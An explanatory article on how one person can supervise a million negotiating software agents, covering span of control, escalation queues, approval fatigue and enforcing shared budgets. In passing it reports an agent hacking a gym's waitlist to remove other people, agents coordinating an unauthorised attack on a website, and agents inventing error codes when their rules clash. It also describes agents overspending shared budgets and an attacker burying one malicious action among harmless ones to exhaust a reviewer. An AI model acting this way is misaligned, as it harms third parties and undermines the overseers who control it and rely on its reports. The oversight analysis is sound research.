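# How one person can supervise a very large population of negotiating software agents

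## What it means for one person to supervise a million agents

A software agent is a program that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies now use agents, most of them built on the large language models behind chatbots, to check invoices, write code, watch stock levels and buy supplies. As the number of agents grows, they spend more time dealing with each other, dividing up work, sharing computing capacity and negotiating prices. Managers of people rely on seeing some of what passes between their subordinates, or at least on being able to look. The manager of a hundred thousand programs that exchange messages day and night cannot do that, and has to stay in charge by other means. Computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem for decades under the name of multi-agent systems. Work on it also draws on economics, which studies how to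 share scarce things among many parties, and on research into how much one human operator can attend to.

### The terms

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from processes: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A process is any ordinary running program. This definition excludes some software that looks very independent, such as a Kubernetes operator, which keeps the programs in a data centre in a prescribed state and may run unattended for months. The operator is not an agent because an engineer wrote down in advance what it does in each situation, whereas an agent works out what to do after it receives a goal.

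An engineer can read and test a fixed procedure before switching it on. The plan an agent will follow next week does not exist yet, so the engineer can test only the system that produces plans. Older agents were easier to check. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast the agents of classic research, whose beliefs, goals and plans a programmer wrote out explicitly, with today's agents, whose behaviour comes from a trained model and is hard to inspect. They worry that builders of the new systems will forget what the older field knew, and automated negotiation was one of that field's main subjects.

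A *population* is all the agents that share resources or limits, whether they have one owner or many. If two companies' agents draw on the same pool of computing capacity, those agents are one population, at least with respect to that capacity. The *supervisor* is always the person responsible for the population, although engineers often use the word for a program that watches other programs.

*Negotiation* is an exchange of offers by which agents settle who does, gets or pays what. Foster contrasts it with scheduling, in which an operating system allocates processor time and the programs have no say. Many large agent systems involve no negotiation. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, OpenAI and two partners set thousands of agents to work on data from mouse brain cells, assigning each agent one genetic change,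 and combined the findings in 32 minutes. Each agent could do its part without knowing about the others. Supervising a million such agents would be a matter of quality control, which is simpler than supervising a million agents that negotiate.

Last, a *system-wide limit* is a condition on the combined behaviour of all the agents, such as a cap on total spending. A million agents can together break such a limit even if each behaves properly, so checking any single agent's record won't reveal the problem. Foster cites the precedent of the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated traders reacted to one another and amplified a market collapse.

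### One owner or many

A population of agents may be a fleet, in which one company owns every agent. Microsoft reports more than 100,000 agents on its own internal systems, built by its employees and teams under governance rules for the whole organisation. A population may instead be open, with agents that serve many different people and share only a meeting place, such as a marketplace or data centre.

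Negotiation differs between a population owned by one company and an open one. If two agents of the same company compete for a slot on a server, the company owns both sides and can overrule the outcome or do away with the contest. In an open population, each agent represents somebody else's interests, so one side's gain may be another's real loss, and an agent may do well for its user by bluffing. The supervisor of an open population can set rules, refuse an action or remove an agent, but cannot rewrite the agents' goals and often cannot see their instructions.

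Open populations are already forming without anyone having planned them. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that his personal agent noticed an airline credit was about to expire and, when he told it to, asked the airline for an extension. He expects such agents to overwhelm companies' customer service with requests for better deals. Once the companies respond with their own agents, the agents on both sides form a population with no single owner. A fleet that buys from outsiders falls between the two cases, because its owner controls only one side of each deal.

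### What "served by" adds

Supervising agents is different from being served by them. An air traffic controller supervises aircraft but doesn't benefit from their arrival, while the user of a personal assistant is served by it but may hardly supervise it. When a population of agents serves its supervisor, the same person sets the agents' goals, receives the results and is responsible for the agents' conduct.

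When the supervisor is also the person whose money is at stake, the job is in some ways easier, because they can choose between speed and thrift without consulting a committee. But this also removes a check. Someone who is pleased with a result has little reason to ask how it came about, and with a million agents the results arrive only as totals of what was bought and spent. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, mentions a case from Australia in which an agent got its user into a Pilates class by hacking into the gym's system and removing other people from the waiting list. The goal was harmless and the agent achieved it, but whoever lost a place had a fair complaint, and the user was the obvious person to bring it to.

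### The tension

Agents in a large population must settle matters among themselves, because no person can read all their messages. Supervising them is difficult because an agreement between agents is still not permission from the person.

Permission is the less obvious half. Foster separates capability from authority. An agent may be able to spend money or delete a database without anyone having authorised it to do so for the goal at hand. If two purchasing agents may each spend up to ten dollars and they agree to buy something together for thirty, the purchase may be sensible and each may have dealt honestly with the other, but neither of them, alone or together, has the authority to spend thirty dollars. Foster holds that an agent handing a task to another agent should be able to pass on only part of its own permissions, budget and scope. The same reasoning covers bargains, because agents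 cannot create by agreement a permission that none of them had.

People often give standing permissions, and these work within narrow bounds. But an owner who approves in advance whatever their agents agree on has approved things that nobody has thought of yet. The owner has also approved each agreement separately, when the harm may come only from their combined effect. Language models add a problem of their own. An agent processes messages from other agents with the same mechanism it uses to interpret its owner's instructions, so, as Foster points out, nothing in the structure separates an observation from a command. A message claiming that the owner has already approved a purchase may affect the receiving agent in the same way as a real approval.

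Good teamwork among the agents does not help either. In One Useful Thing, Mollick discusses an incident earlier in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents formed teams and communicated in ways that no one had planned, and used this coordination to attack a website. They did not shirk at one another's expense, and some gave up their own scores for the good of the group. Human organisations work hard to get staff to cooperate like that, but here nobody had authorised the attack. Mollick concludes that the old conflict of interest between employer and employee has moved, and now lies between the agents as a group and the people they work for.

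Foster proposes a small trusted mechanism, outside the agent, that can refuse a wrong action, rather than trying to prove that the agent will never decide to take one. The supervisor gives general permissions in advance, and the mechanism applies them to cases the supervisor never sees. Oversight then consists mostly of deciding where to direct limited human attention.

### Early work

This worry predates language models. In the late 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a programme called Control of Agent Based Systems. In the slides *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, its manager, Hendler (2000), gives the aim as learning "to safely control, coordinate and manage large systems of autonomous software agents", and warns that nobody yet had methods to keep a large mixed set of agents from clogging networks, wasting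 resources and shutting systems down. Schmorrow (2002), in *The DARPA Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) Program*, written in the programme's final year, describes control strategies for anything from small teams to thousands of agents, including auctions and voting. Nicholas Jennings, whom Bădică and colleagues list among the founders of the field, later worked with others on what they called human-agent collectives, in which people and software form temporary teams and control passes back and forth between them as the task changes. The agents of those years mostly carried out policies that people had written for them, which Foster thinks is why so much of the early vision was never put into practice.

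### How large the real cases are

The clearest measure of the present scale of agent groups is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The result, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down even when the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the successful group at about 10,000 agents running at the same time. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on the problem took 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine every second. A person who spent ten seconds on each message and never slept would need more than 300 days to read them.

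The researchers chose the problems and split the agents into groups that could send messages only within the group. They gave the groups different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof. When about a hundred agents unexpectedly settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. Partway through, they switched to a more fully trained version of the model. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. One of the researchers, Dan Roberts, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", TechSpot reports. Monitoring and isolation stayed in place throughout.

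One Useful Thing describes the run as agents organising themselves, and Mollick asks there how a human manager could have decided which of the 2.7 million messages mattered. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, because people chose the goals and moved resources but did not intervene in the agents' messages.

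They could do this for reasons that do not carry over to agents with money to spend. The agents worked from a stored copy of the internet, and their messages to one another committed nobody to anything. The run produced a single proof, and another model needed only 17 more hours to put it into Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step. If much of the 2.7 million messages was nonsense, it did no harm. A day's purchasing does not end in a single product that a machine can check, and a foolish agreement costs money within hours. The run was also the work of a team, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. A hundred times as many agents, working as hard for as long, would probably cost hundreds of millions.

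Larger head counts are misleading. Moltbook, a social network for agents that drew wide attention early in 2026, advertised 1.5 million of them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts how the security company got into the site's unprotected database and found about 17,000 people behind the accounts, or some 88 agents per person. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that anyone could create millions of agents there "with a simple loop command", and that the site could not tell an agent from a person running a script. Registering a million agents therefore takes a few lines of code and no supervision. Even research programmes aim lower than a million. According to The Debrief, DARPA's *DICE*, which seeks self-organising collectives that remain under human control, plans to reach 100,000 agents, in simulation only.

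As of December 2026, nobody has documented one person supervising a million interacting agents. One former technology executive told Clark that he had learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once.

### An invented company

This section uses an invented example because no real case provides the numbers. A company has a million purchasing agents and one supervisor, who sets their goals, receives what they buy and is responsible for how they behave. The agents negotiate prices, and they negotiate with one another over who orders what and who gets computing capacity. Each agent closes 20 deals a day, with each deal counted once, under the agent that buys. Three limits apply to the whole system.

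| | Whole population, per day | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 20 million | 20 |
| Total spending | at most $1 million | $1 |
| Shared computing capacity | at most 600,000 units | 0.6 units |
| Spending with any one supplier | at most 25% of the total | none |

The deals are tiny, averaging five cents if the agents spend the whole budget. The last row has no figure per agent because the limit applies only to the agents as a group. One agent can buy everything from a single supplier without harm as long as enough others buy elsewhere.

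The supervisor can make 240 decisions a day, or one for every 83,333 deals. If the supervisor used all 240 to approve individual purchases, the other 19,999,760 deals would go through without a human seeing them.

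## Working out how much one supervisor can handle

A supervisor who divided an eight-hour day equally among a million agents would have about 29 milliseconds for each. The supervisor therefore has to leave nearly every agent alone nearly all the time, and needs to know how many agents one person can supervise this way before problems go unnoticed. This is the supervisor's *span*, the number of agents one person can handle at a stated error rate. The definition includes an error rate because a supervisor who doesn't read purchases before approving them can approve a thousand an hour.

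### Time alone and time with the person

Roboticists faced this problem before the makers of software agents did. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person needs to get it going again. One robot therefore takes up a share of the person's time equal to the effort divided by the sum of the two. Turning that fraction upside down gives the *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once:

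fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

A robot that runs for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is five. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other four work unattended, and the first stops again just as the supervisor finishes with the fifth. The former technology executive who told Clark that two or three agents were the limit had a low fan-out by this measure, since a fan-out of three means that each agent works alone for only twice as long as it then needs help.

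The purchasing company's supervisor spends two minutes on each decision and so can make 240 in an eight-hour day. Attending to each of a million agents once would take two million minutes, or 4,167 working days, which is more than 16 years at 250 working days a year. Each agent would close 83,333 deals before the supervisor returned to it, so the formula gives a fan-out of a million only if an agent can make about 83,000 deals in a row without needing anyone.

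Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats effort as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich point out that effort rises with the number of robots, since the person has to remember each one's state and abilities, and short-term memory is limited. Neglect time is also hard to define. It depends on what counts as acceptable work and on trust, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. Current progress can be misleading too, since a robot may be approaching its target quickly but heading into a dead end.

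For these reasons it is better to measure fan-out than to calculate it. Olsen and Goodrich propose giving a person more robots than they can use and counting, at intervals, how many are working acceptably. Another way is to add robots until the results stop improving, though this takes many trials. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then rearrange the equation to calculate interaction effort from the measured fan-out and the time the robots stay active. This is useful because most of the effort is thinking, which keystroke logs don't capture.

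### One order for many agents

A supervisor's effort grows with the number of things they have to direct separately, which may be far fewer than the number of agents. Lowering the price ceiling for all the agents at once is one decision, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. But a supervisor who splits them into 240 groups with different instructions has to remember each group's aims and check its results, which takes eight hours at two minutes per group. The work grows further when an order to one group changes what another should do, since 240 groups make 28,680 pairs. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify the tasks of human-robot teams by how complex they are to control, for much the same reason.

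*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes from field trials that one person can. In November 2021, at a US Army urban training site, a single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent ground robots and small drones through a mock town. In several shifts the fleet exceeded a hundred vehicles, some of them simulated. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates crossed the threshold for overload.

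The commanders found it easy to launch a prepared plan for many vehicles but exhausting to pick vehicles one by one. One felt "red lined" when the software that assigned vehicles to tasks could not be trusted to tell real drones from simulated ones. The commander then had to choose each drone by hand, knowing a mistake could endanger the crew on the ground.

The trials had only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety and passed on instructions. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of a different task. Most importantly, they measured the commanders' workload, and a supervisor can feel comfortable while missing things. The trials are good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots with group orders, but they don't show how many robots one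 person can supervise at a stated error rate.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, did measure errors, in a much simpler task. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in which one drone vanished partway through, and asked what colour it had been. When the number of drones changed by two between clips, accuracy hardly changed, but people reported at least as much effort after a decrease as after no change, and often more. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to name one manageable number for all swarms, since it varies with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the robots. Their task covered only watching, most of which software can do, but it suggests that a span measured under a steady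 load will be too high when the load fluctuates.

### When questions arrive faster than answers

Fan-out is about averages, and a supervisor also has to answer in time. An *escalation* passes a decision from an agent, or from software that watches agents, to the supervisor. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, treats escalations as customers in a queue. The average wait depends on how many arrive per hour, how many decisions one person makes per hour and how many people are answering. For a single supervisor the formula comes down to this:

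average wait = load / (decisions per hour − arrivals per hour)

Load is the number of questions arriving per hour divided by the number of decisions the supervisor can make per hour. The average wait, in hours, is the load divided by the difference between those two rates. The company's supervisor can make 30 decisions an hour. If 24 questions arrive per hour, the load is 0.8 and the wait is 0.8 / 6 = 0.133 hours, or 8 minutes. If 28.5 arrive, the load is 0.95 and the wait is 0.95 / 1.5 = 0.633 hours, or 38 minutes. Less than a fifth more questions makes the wait nearly five times as long, because a supervisor who is busy almost every minute has little time to catch up after falling behind. At 30 questions per hour, the queue never settles at a stable length.

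Besanson compares the wait with the *reversibility window*, the time during which an action can still be undone at acceptable cost. If the wait is longer, the person is only nominally in the loop. In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is held for up to 10 minutes, and the system refuses it if nobody has answered by then. With an average wait of 8 minutes, 37% of the answers would come too late, because the same assumptions imply that waits vary a great deal and the decision itself takes another two minutes.

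| Escalations per hour | Per eight-hour day | Average wait | Answers later than 10 minutes | Share of all deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 | 1.3 minutes | 5% | one in 208,000 |
| 15 | 120 | 2 minutes | 8% | one in 167,000 |
| 24 | 192 | 8 minutes | 37% | one in 104,000 |
| 28.5 | 228 | 38 minutes | 78% | one in 88,000 |

A company that wants 95% of answers within ten minutes can therefore send its supervisor about 96 decisions a day, 40% of the 240 that the supervisor could make. The limit is a little higher if the system drops overdue requests, because the requests behind them move up. Escalating 1% of deals would produce 200,000 decisions a day, enough to fully occupy 833 supervisors.

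Deals also differ in how long they can be cancelled. If a supplier accepts cancellations until the evening, a 38-minute wait in the queue may do no harm. Computing capacity bought for the next minute cannot be returned, so any queue is too slow for such deals and the supervisor has to set a general rule for them in advance.

Besanson's formula also assumes that escalations arrive independently of one another, which will not be true of a million agents that buy from the same suppliers. When a large supplier raises its prices, thousands of agents may run into the same problem within minutes, and waits will then be far longer than those in the table.

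### Taking over from an agent

Two minutes per decision is an assumption. The actual time an intervention takes, and how much it helps, depend on the state in which the agent leaves the negotiation.

The best evidence on how much one supervisor can handle comes from a randomised experiment that Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, ran in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 customer-service chats from 647 workers. For 17 days, 302 of the workers supervised an agent that handled routine chats, and dealt with the harder ones themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker when it detected a problem, and workers could also step in on their own judgement.

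The routine chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem did not change significantly. The harder chats, which the agent never touched, were 1.8% shorter than in the control group, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers with an agent switched away from them less often. So the agent freed some attention for other work, but these workers were handling only about three chats at a time, far fewer than thousands.

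Of the 11,069 chats that the agent took on, only 35% ended without a worker stepping in. That share is out of date, since agents have improved enormously since 2024. The differences between kinds of takeover are more likely to last:

- When the software passed on a question that was beyond the agent, the workers did as well as those who had handled similar chats from the start, but the chats took 19% longer.
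- When it passed on a chat because the customer was already frustrated, the chats took 41% longer, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points.
- When workers stepped in unprompted, which they tended to do earlier, the chats took 9.5% longer and ratings were 0.52 points lower.

Workers who inherited a frustrated customer also wrote fewer messages and looked for fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers had decided the chat could not be saved. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment, because they match each chat with a similar one from the control group, and customers who lose their temper may differ in ways the matching misses. The pattern is still plausible, and it affects how many agents one person can supervise, because late escalations take more of the supervisor's time and achieve less.

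Small overruns quickly lengthen a queue. If the company's supervisor took two minutes and twenty seconds per decision instead of two minutes, the average wait at 24 escalations an hour would rise from 8 minutes to 33.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Supervisors can be wrong as well as slow, and they make more mistakes under the conditions that supervision creates. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people get so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Fatigue builds up over the day, but automation bias can affect even the first decision, particularly if the request comes with the agent's recommendation.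 People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence on declining skills comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. For agents, they cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are usually reasonable. They also cite the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. A supervisor who sees one deal in 100,000 would be in this position from the first week. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer who is also the agent's user, as the purchasing supervisor is, has their own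 goal to pursue.

Counting decisions doesn't reveal either weakness. A tired supervisor who stops reading gets faster, so a company that measured the span by throughput would conclude that the span was growing. To find the error rate, the company has to mix in purchases for which it already knows the right answer, and compare the share the supervisor gets right at nine in the morning with the share at five in the afternoon.

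If a reviewer's attention declines with use, sending them more cases might make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents, labelled by hand as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Simple rules and a language model scored the actions for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. Under the most generous assumptions, the reviewer was perfect for 50 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Safety was best when 72% of the actions went to the reviewer. At that rate 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. When reliability began to fall after 10 or 25 reviews, the best rate was 64%. More review does harm in this model because harmless cases use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous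 ones.

No human reviewers took part in this experiment, and Turan acknowledges that the peak follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The percentages would not carry over to the purchasing company, where reviewing 72% of deals would mean 14.4 million reviews a day. A limit on the number of reviews might carry over, since 72% of 125 is only 90. On Turan's curve, a supervisor who made all 240 decisions without a chance to recover would catch about 43% of the bad deals among them, and one who made 96 would catch about 78%. Real reviewers take breaks, and they also make mistakes when fresh, so these figures only illustrate how much the answer depends on the assumed curve.

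An attacker can also exploit fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hid a single malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26%, it took about 100. Outside sellers could try the same on the purchasing company by making many odd but innocent offers before the dishonest one.

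### Whether better tools and better agents solve the problem

Julie Adams, who led the study of workload in the robot trials, does not regard the span as fixed. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams was not at all surprised that one person could manage more than a hundred vehicles. Commanders chose from a set of plays, as a quarterback does, and their display left out whatever they did not need. The vehicles also dealt with many problems themselves. For instance, a drone with a low battery called in its own replacement. In the fan-out formula, the plays and the display reduce the effort, and the vehicles' self-reliance lengthens the neglect time.

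Giving orders to whole groups lets one supervisor handle more agents, but it also makes each mistake bigger. If better tools let the purchasing company's supervisor settle a whole group's affairs with one decision, the supervisor could attend to all 240 groups of about 4,167 agents every day. Each decision would then govern 83,333 deals worth up to $4,167, and a careless one would go wrong for all of them. The supervisor would also judge each group by a summary, and a few dozen misbehaving agents may not noticeably change an average taken over four thousand.

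More reliable agents help in a more straightforward way, up to a point. If one deal in 10,000 goes wrong, the company has 2,000 bad deals a day. At one in 100,000 it has 200, about as many as one person can look at. However, software has to pick those 200 out of 20 million. If it also flags one good deal in a thousand by mistake, it will send the supervisor 20,000 false alarms a day, which is work for 83 people, and improving the purchasing agents will not reduce that number. To keep false alarms alone down to 24 an hour, the software would have to be wrong about fewer than one good deal in 104,000. When one person supervises a million agents, the accuracy of this software may well matter more than the reliability of the agents.

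Besanson also suggests telling agents the limits in advance so that they propose fewer deals that someone has to stop. If this halved the company's escalations from 24 an hour to 12, the average wait would fall from 8 minutes to 80 seconds. Besanson expects that in an overloaded system this can help more than hiring. By the queue formula, a second supervisor would help more here, cutting the wait to about 23 seconds, but the company would have to pay another salary. With a large staff, telling agents the limits would help more, since adding one person to hundreds changes little.

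Better agents are usually also faster and busier. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that when agents delegate to other agents, activity speeds up and failures have consequences sooner. They say a human's presence alone does not guarantee oversight, partly because the operator has less time to intervene and supervising adds to the workload. If the company's agents became ten times as reliable and closed ten times as many deals, the supervisor would still face the same number of bad deals, and would probably have less time to undo them.

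## Stating the system-wide limits and giving each an owner

A supervisor who sees one deal in 100,000 has to control the others through written instructions. The purchasing company's supervisor must turn a goal like "Buy what we need, cheaply, and don't depend too much on anyone" into conditions that are plainly true or false before software can test deals against them.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) treats each system-wide limit as a function that takes the state of the whole multi-agent system (MAS) and the actions of all its agents, and returns either "safe" or "violate". One example is a ceiling of 0.3 on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one party has everything. To write a limit this way, the supervisor has to decide which quantity to measure, over what period, and how much is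 too much.

The company's rule of "at most 25% of spending with any one supplier" doesn't specify the period over which to measure spending. If the share is calculated daily, the first purchase of the day always breaks the rule, because one supplier then has 100% of the total. The supervisor could measure the share over the past 30 days instead, or replace the percentage with a limit of $250,000 a day, a quarter of the budget. The dollar limit is easier to check but looser. On a day when the agents spend only $600,000, it would let one supplier receive 42% of the total.

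### Six kinds of limit

| Kind | Example | Can an agent check it from what it sees alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At most $1 million a day | No |
| Rate | At most 500 orders a second through the payment system | No |
| Concentration | At most 25% of spending with one supplier | No |
| Mutual exclusion | Only one agent at a time bargains with a given supplier | No, unless each supplier has a fixed agent |
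| Outright ban | No purchases from suppliers on a sanctions list | Yes, with the current list |
| Outcome visible only in aggregate | The agents' buying must not push up the price of a part | No, and often nobody can until afterwards |

A rate limit caps the total over a short period, so agents can easily break it by accident. The company's agents close an average of 231 deals a second, though each agent buys only once every 72 minutes. If they all started work at nine by making a purchase, a million orders would arrive at once, even though no agent had done anything unusual.

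Mutual exclusion matters here because two agents of the same company may bid against each other without knowing it. The supervisor can assign each supplier to one agent in advance, so that each agent can check this limit using only its own list of suppliers.

Even a simple ban, such as a list of suppliers to avoid, is safer with a check outside the agent. Language models can compare a supplier's name with a list, but they don't do so reliably. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), which draws on 4,416 trials with models from seven companies, found that models obey prohibitions less as a conversation grows longer but keep following instructions to do something.

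When an outcome exists only in aggregate, there may be no single deal to refuse. If 100,000 agents order the same part on the same morning, its price may rise even though each order is too small to move it. Alqithami defines this kind of harm as a pattern of violations that persists although no agent's own policy contains it. The only option is to measure the outcome and then correct the agents. In Alqithami's simulations, most of them with up to 100 agents, software detected planted violations after a median of 71 steps. Its corrections reduced the share of compromised interactions by a median of only 12%, so a supervisor should rely least on limits of this kind.

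### Limits, objectives and clashes

A limit is a condition the agents must never break, while an objective is a quantity they should improve. Suppose a bargain would save $5,000 next week but put today's spending $10 over a $1,000,000 cap. The agent must reject the bargain if the cap is a limit, but should take it if low spending is only an objective.

Caps and bans cannot clash with one another, because an agent that buys nothing satisfies them all. Limits can clash when one of them requires action. For example, if the company must keep five days' stock of a medicine and the only supplier with any left has already reached its 25% cap, the agent will break a rule whatever it does. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from the artificial intelligence research group at JPMorgan Chase, found that when no honest answer satisfies all their rules, agents make things up, such as error codes, and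 continue to do so once they start.

The supervisor therefore has to rank the limits beforehand. Law offers a model, which *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) sets out in formal logic. The lowest rules regulate what people do, and higher ones, such as human rights charters, constrain the content of the lower ones. A company could rank its legal duties first, the stock rule second and the supplier rule third. Software would then remove the options that break each limit, in that order, and use the objective to choose among the rest. If applying a lower-ranked limit would leave no options, the software would skip that limit and record the breach.

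When a limit has an exception, it is better to write the exception into the limit, as in "at most 25% with one supplier, unless stock would fall below five days."

### Why agents cannot protect a shared budget by themselves

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a budget they share.

Suppose two agents share a budget of 10, and each follows the rule that its own spending must not exceed 10. The first spends 6. The second, which cannot see that purchase, also spends 6. Both have followed the rule, but together they have spent 12. Two or more agents can overspend any budget B this way, since two of them could each spend all of B, for a total of 2B.

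No rule based only on what the second agent sees can solve this, because the agent sees the same thing whether the first has spent 6 or nothing. If the first has spent nothing, a purchase of 6 is fine, but if it has spent 6, only 4 remains. The rule must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either let the pair overspend or turn down a purchase they could afford. Capping each agent at 5, for example, prevents overspending but stops an agent from spending 6 even when the other is idle.

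The alternative is to give the limit an *owner*, the one component that holds the current total and can refuse an action that would break it. The owner records the first purchase and refuses the second, which would bring the total to 12.

In the company, the failure doesn't take any extravagance. If every agent spent $1.10 instead of $1, the total would be $100,000 over budget.

Agents that read the total before they buy still don't own the limit, because two of them can read it at the same moment, both see 10 left and each spend 6. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, includes a test program with this flaw. The program checks the remaining budget before it calls a language model but records the cost only after the call finishes. A corrected version reserves the estimated cost in one indivisible step before the call and refunds any excess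 afterwards.

### Which actions need an owner

The drawback of giving a limit one owner is that every action that touches the limit has to go through one place. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) works out when a system can do without a single owner. A large database keeps copies of its data on many servers, which accept changes separately and merge them later. An *invariant* is a condition that the data must always satisfy. A set of operations is *invariant-confluent* if two copies that start from the same valid state, and each stay valid on their own, always merge into a valid state.

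Bailis and colleagues prove that servers can preserve an invariant without consulting one another if and only if the valid copies their operations produce always merge into a valid whole. The servers must also answer every request and end up with identical copies. If valid copies always merge safely, each server needs to check only its own changes. Suppose instead that two changes are each valid but merge into something invalid. A server that has lost contact with the other has no way to check whether the other change has happened, so it must risk an invalid result, refuse a change that may be fine, or wait.

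The shared budget fails the test because two copies that each show 6 spent merge into one that shows 12, which is over the limit. Whether agents must ask the owner depends on the operation as well as the limit. Cancelling a purchase can never break a spending cap, so agents may cancel without asking. With a minimum stock, they may buy without asking but not cancel.

Slightly changing a requirement can also remove the need for an owner. Two servers might each give a different new employee the number 5, but duplicates are impossible if each server assigns numbers only from its own separate range. The company's agents could number their orders in the same way, with each agent starting its order numbers with its own identifier.

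Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesaler's order processing, and found that ten of its twelve rules need no coordination. If the company's rules are similar, the supervisor has only a few limits that need owners.

Those few can still become bottlenecks. If each conflicting operation takes *d* seconds, an owner can handle at most 1/*d* per second. The company needs 231 a second, which leaves about 4 milliseconds per deal. Bailis and colleagues calculate that two servers in one data centre that must agree on every transaction can manage up to 1,125 a second, which is enough for the average load. If one server is in Virginia and the other in Oregon, the maximum is 12 a second, or about a million deals a day, a twentieth of what the company needs. If the owner locked the total for two seconds while a language model composed an offer,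 it would process only one deal every two seconds. So the owner should do only the arithmetic, and agents should reserve money before they commit to a deal, as in the corrected program.

The theory assumes that the designers know all the operations in advance. Nobody knows what an agent will plan, but agents act through a limited set of tools, such as one that places an order and one that cancels it, and the supervisor's engineers can classify those tools.

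### The TeamBench experiment

Heng tested the need for an owner on *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of three agents. Each agent has different permissions, which the operating system enforces. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor changes files and runs commands, and a Verifier decides whether the work passes. Heng used one model, GPT-6 Sol, throughout.

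The first attempt showed nothing. Over 27 runs on three tasks, a guard meant to protect the budget made no difference, because it counted entries in an internal record while the teams were overspending on shell commands. They issued between 22 and 67 of these against a limit of 20. Heng then ran 60 more trials in which the guard and the grader counted the same thing, and another 15 to compare other ways of protecting the budget. The overspending occurred on a task in which the whole team may run 20 commands:

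| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that sees the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Software holds the count and refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

The limit did not make the work worse. On this task, teams under the refusing software earned an average partial score of 0.874, against 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but they did not have to pass the final sign-off check that the others faced, so the comparison is only rough.

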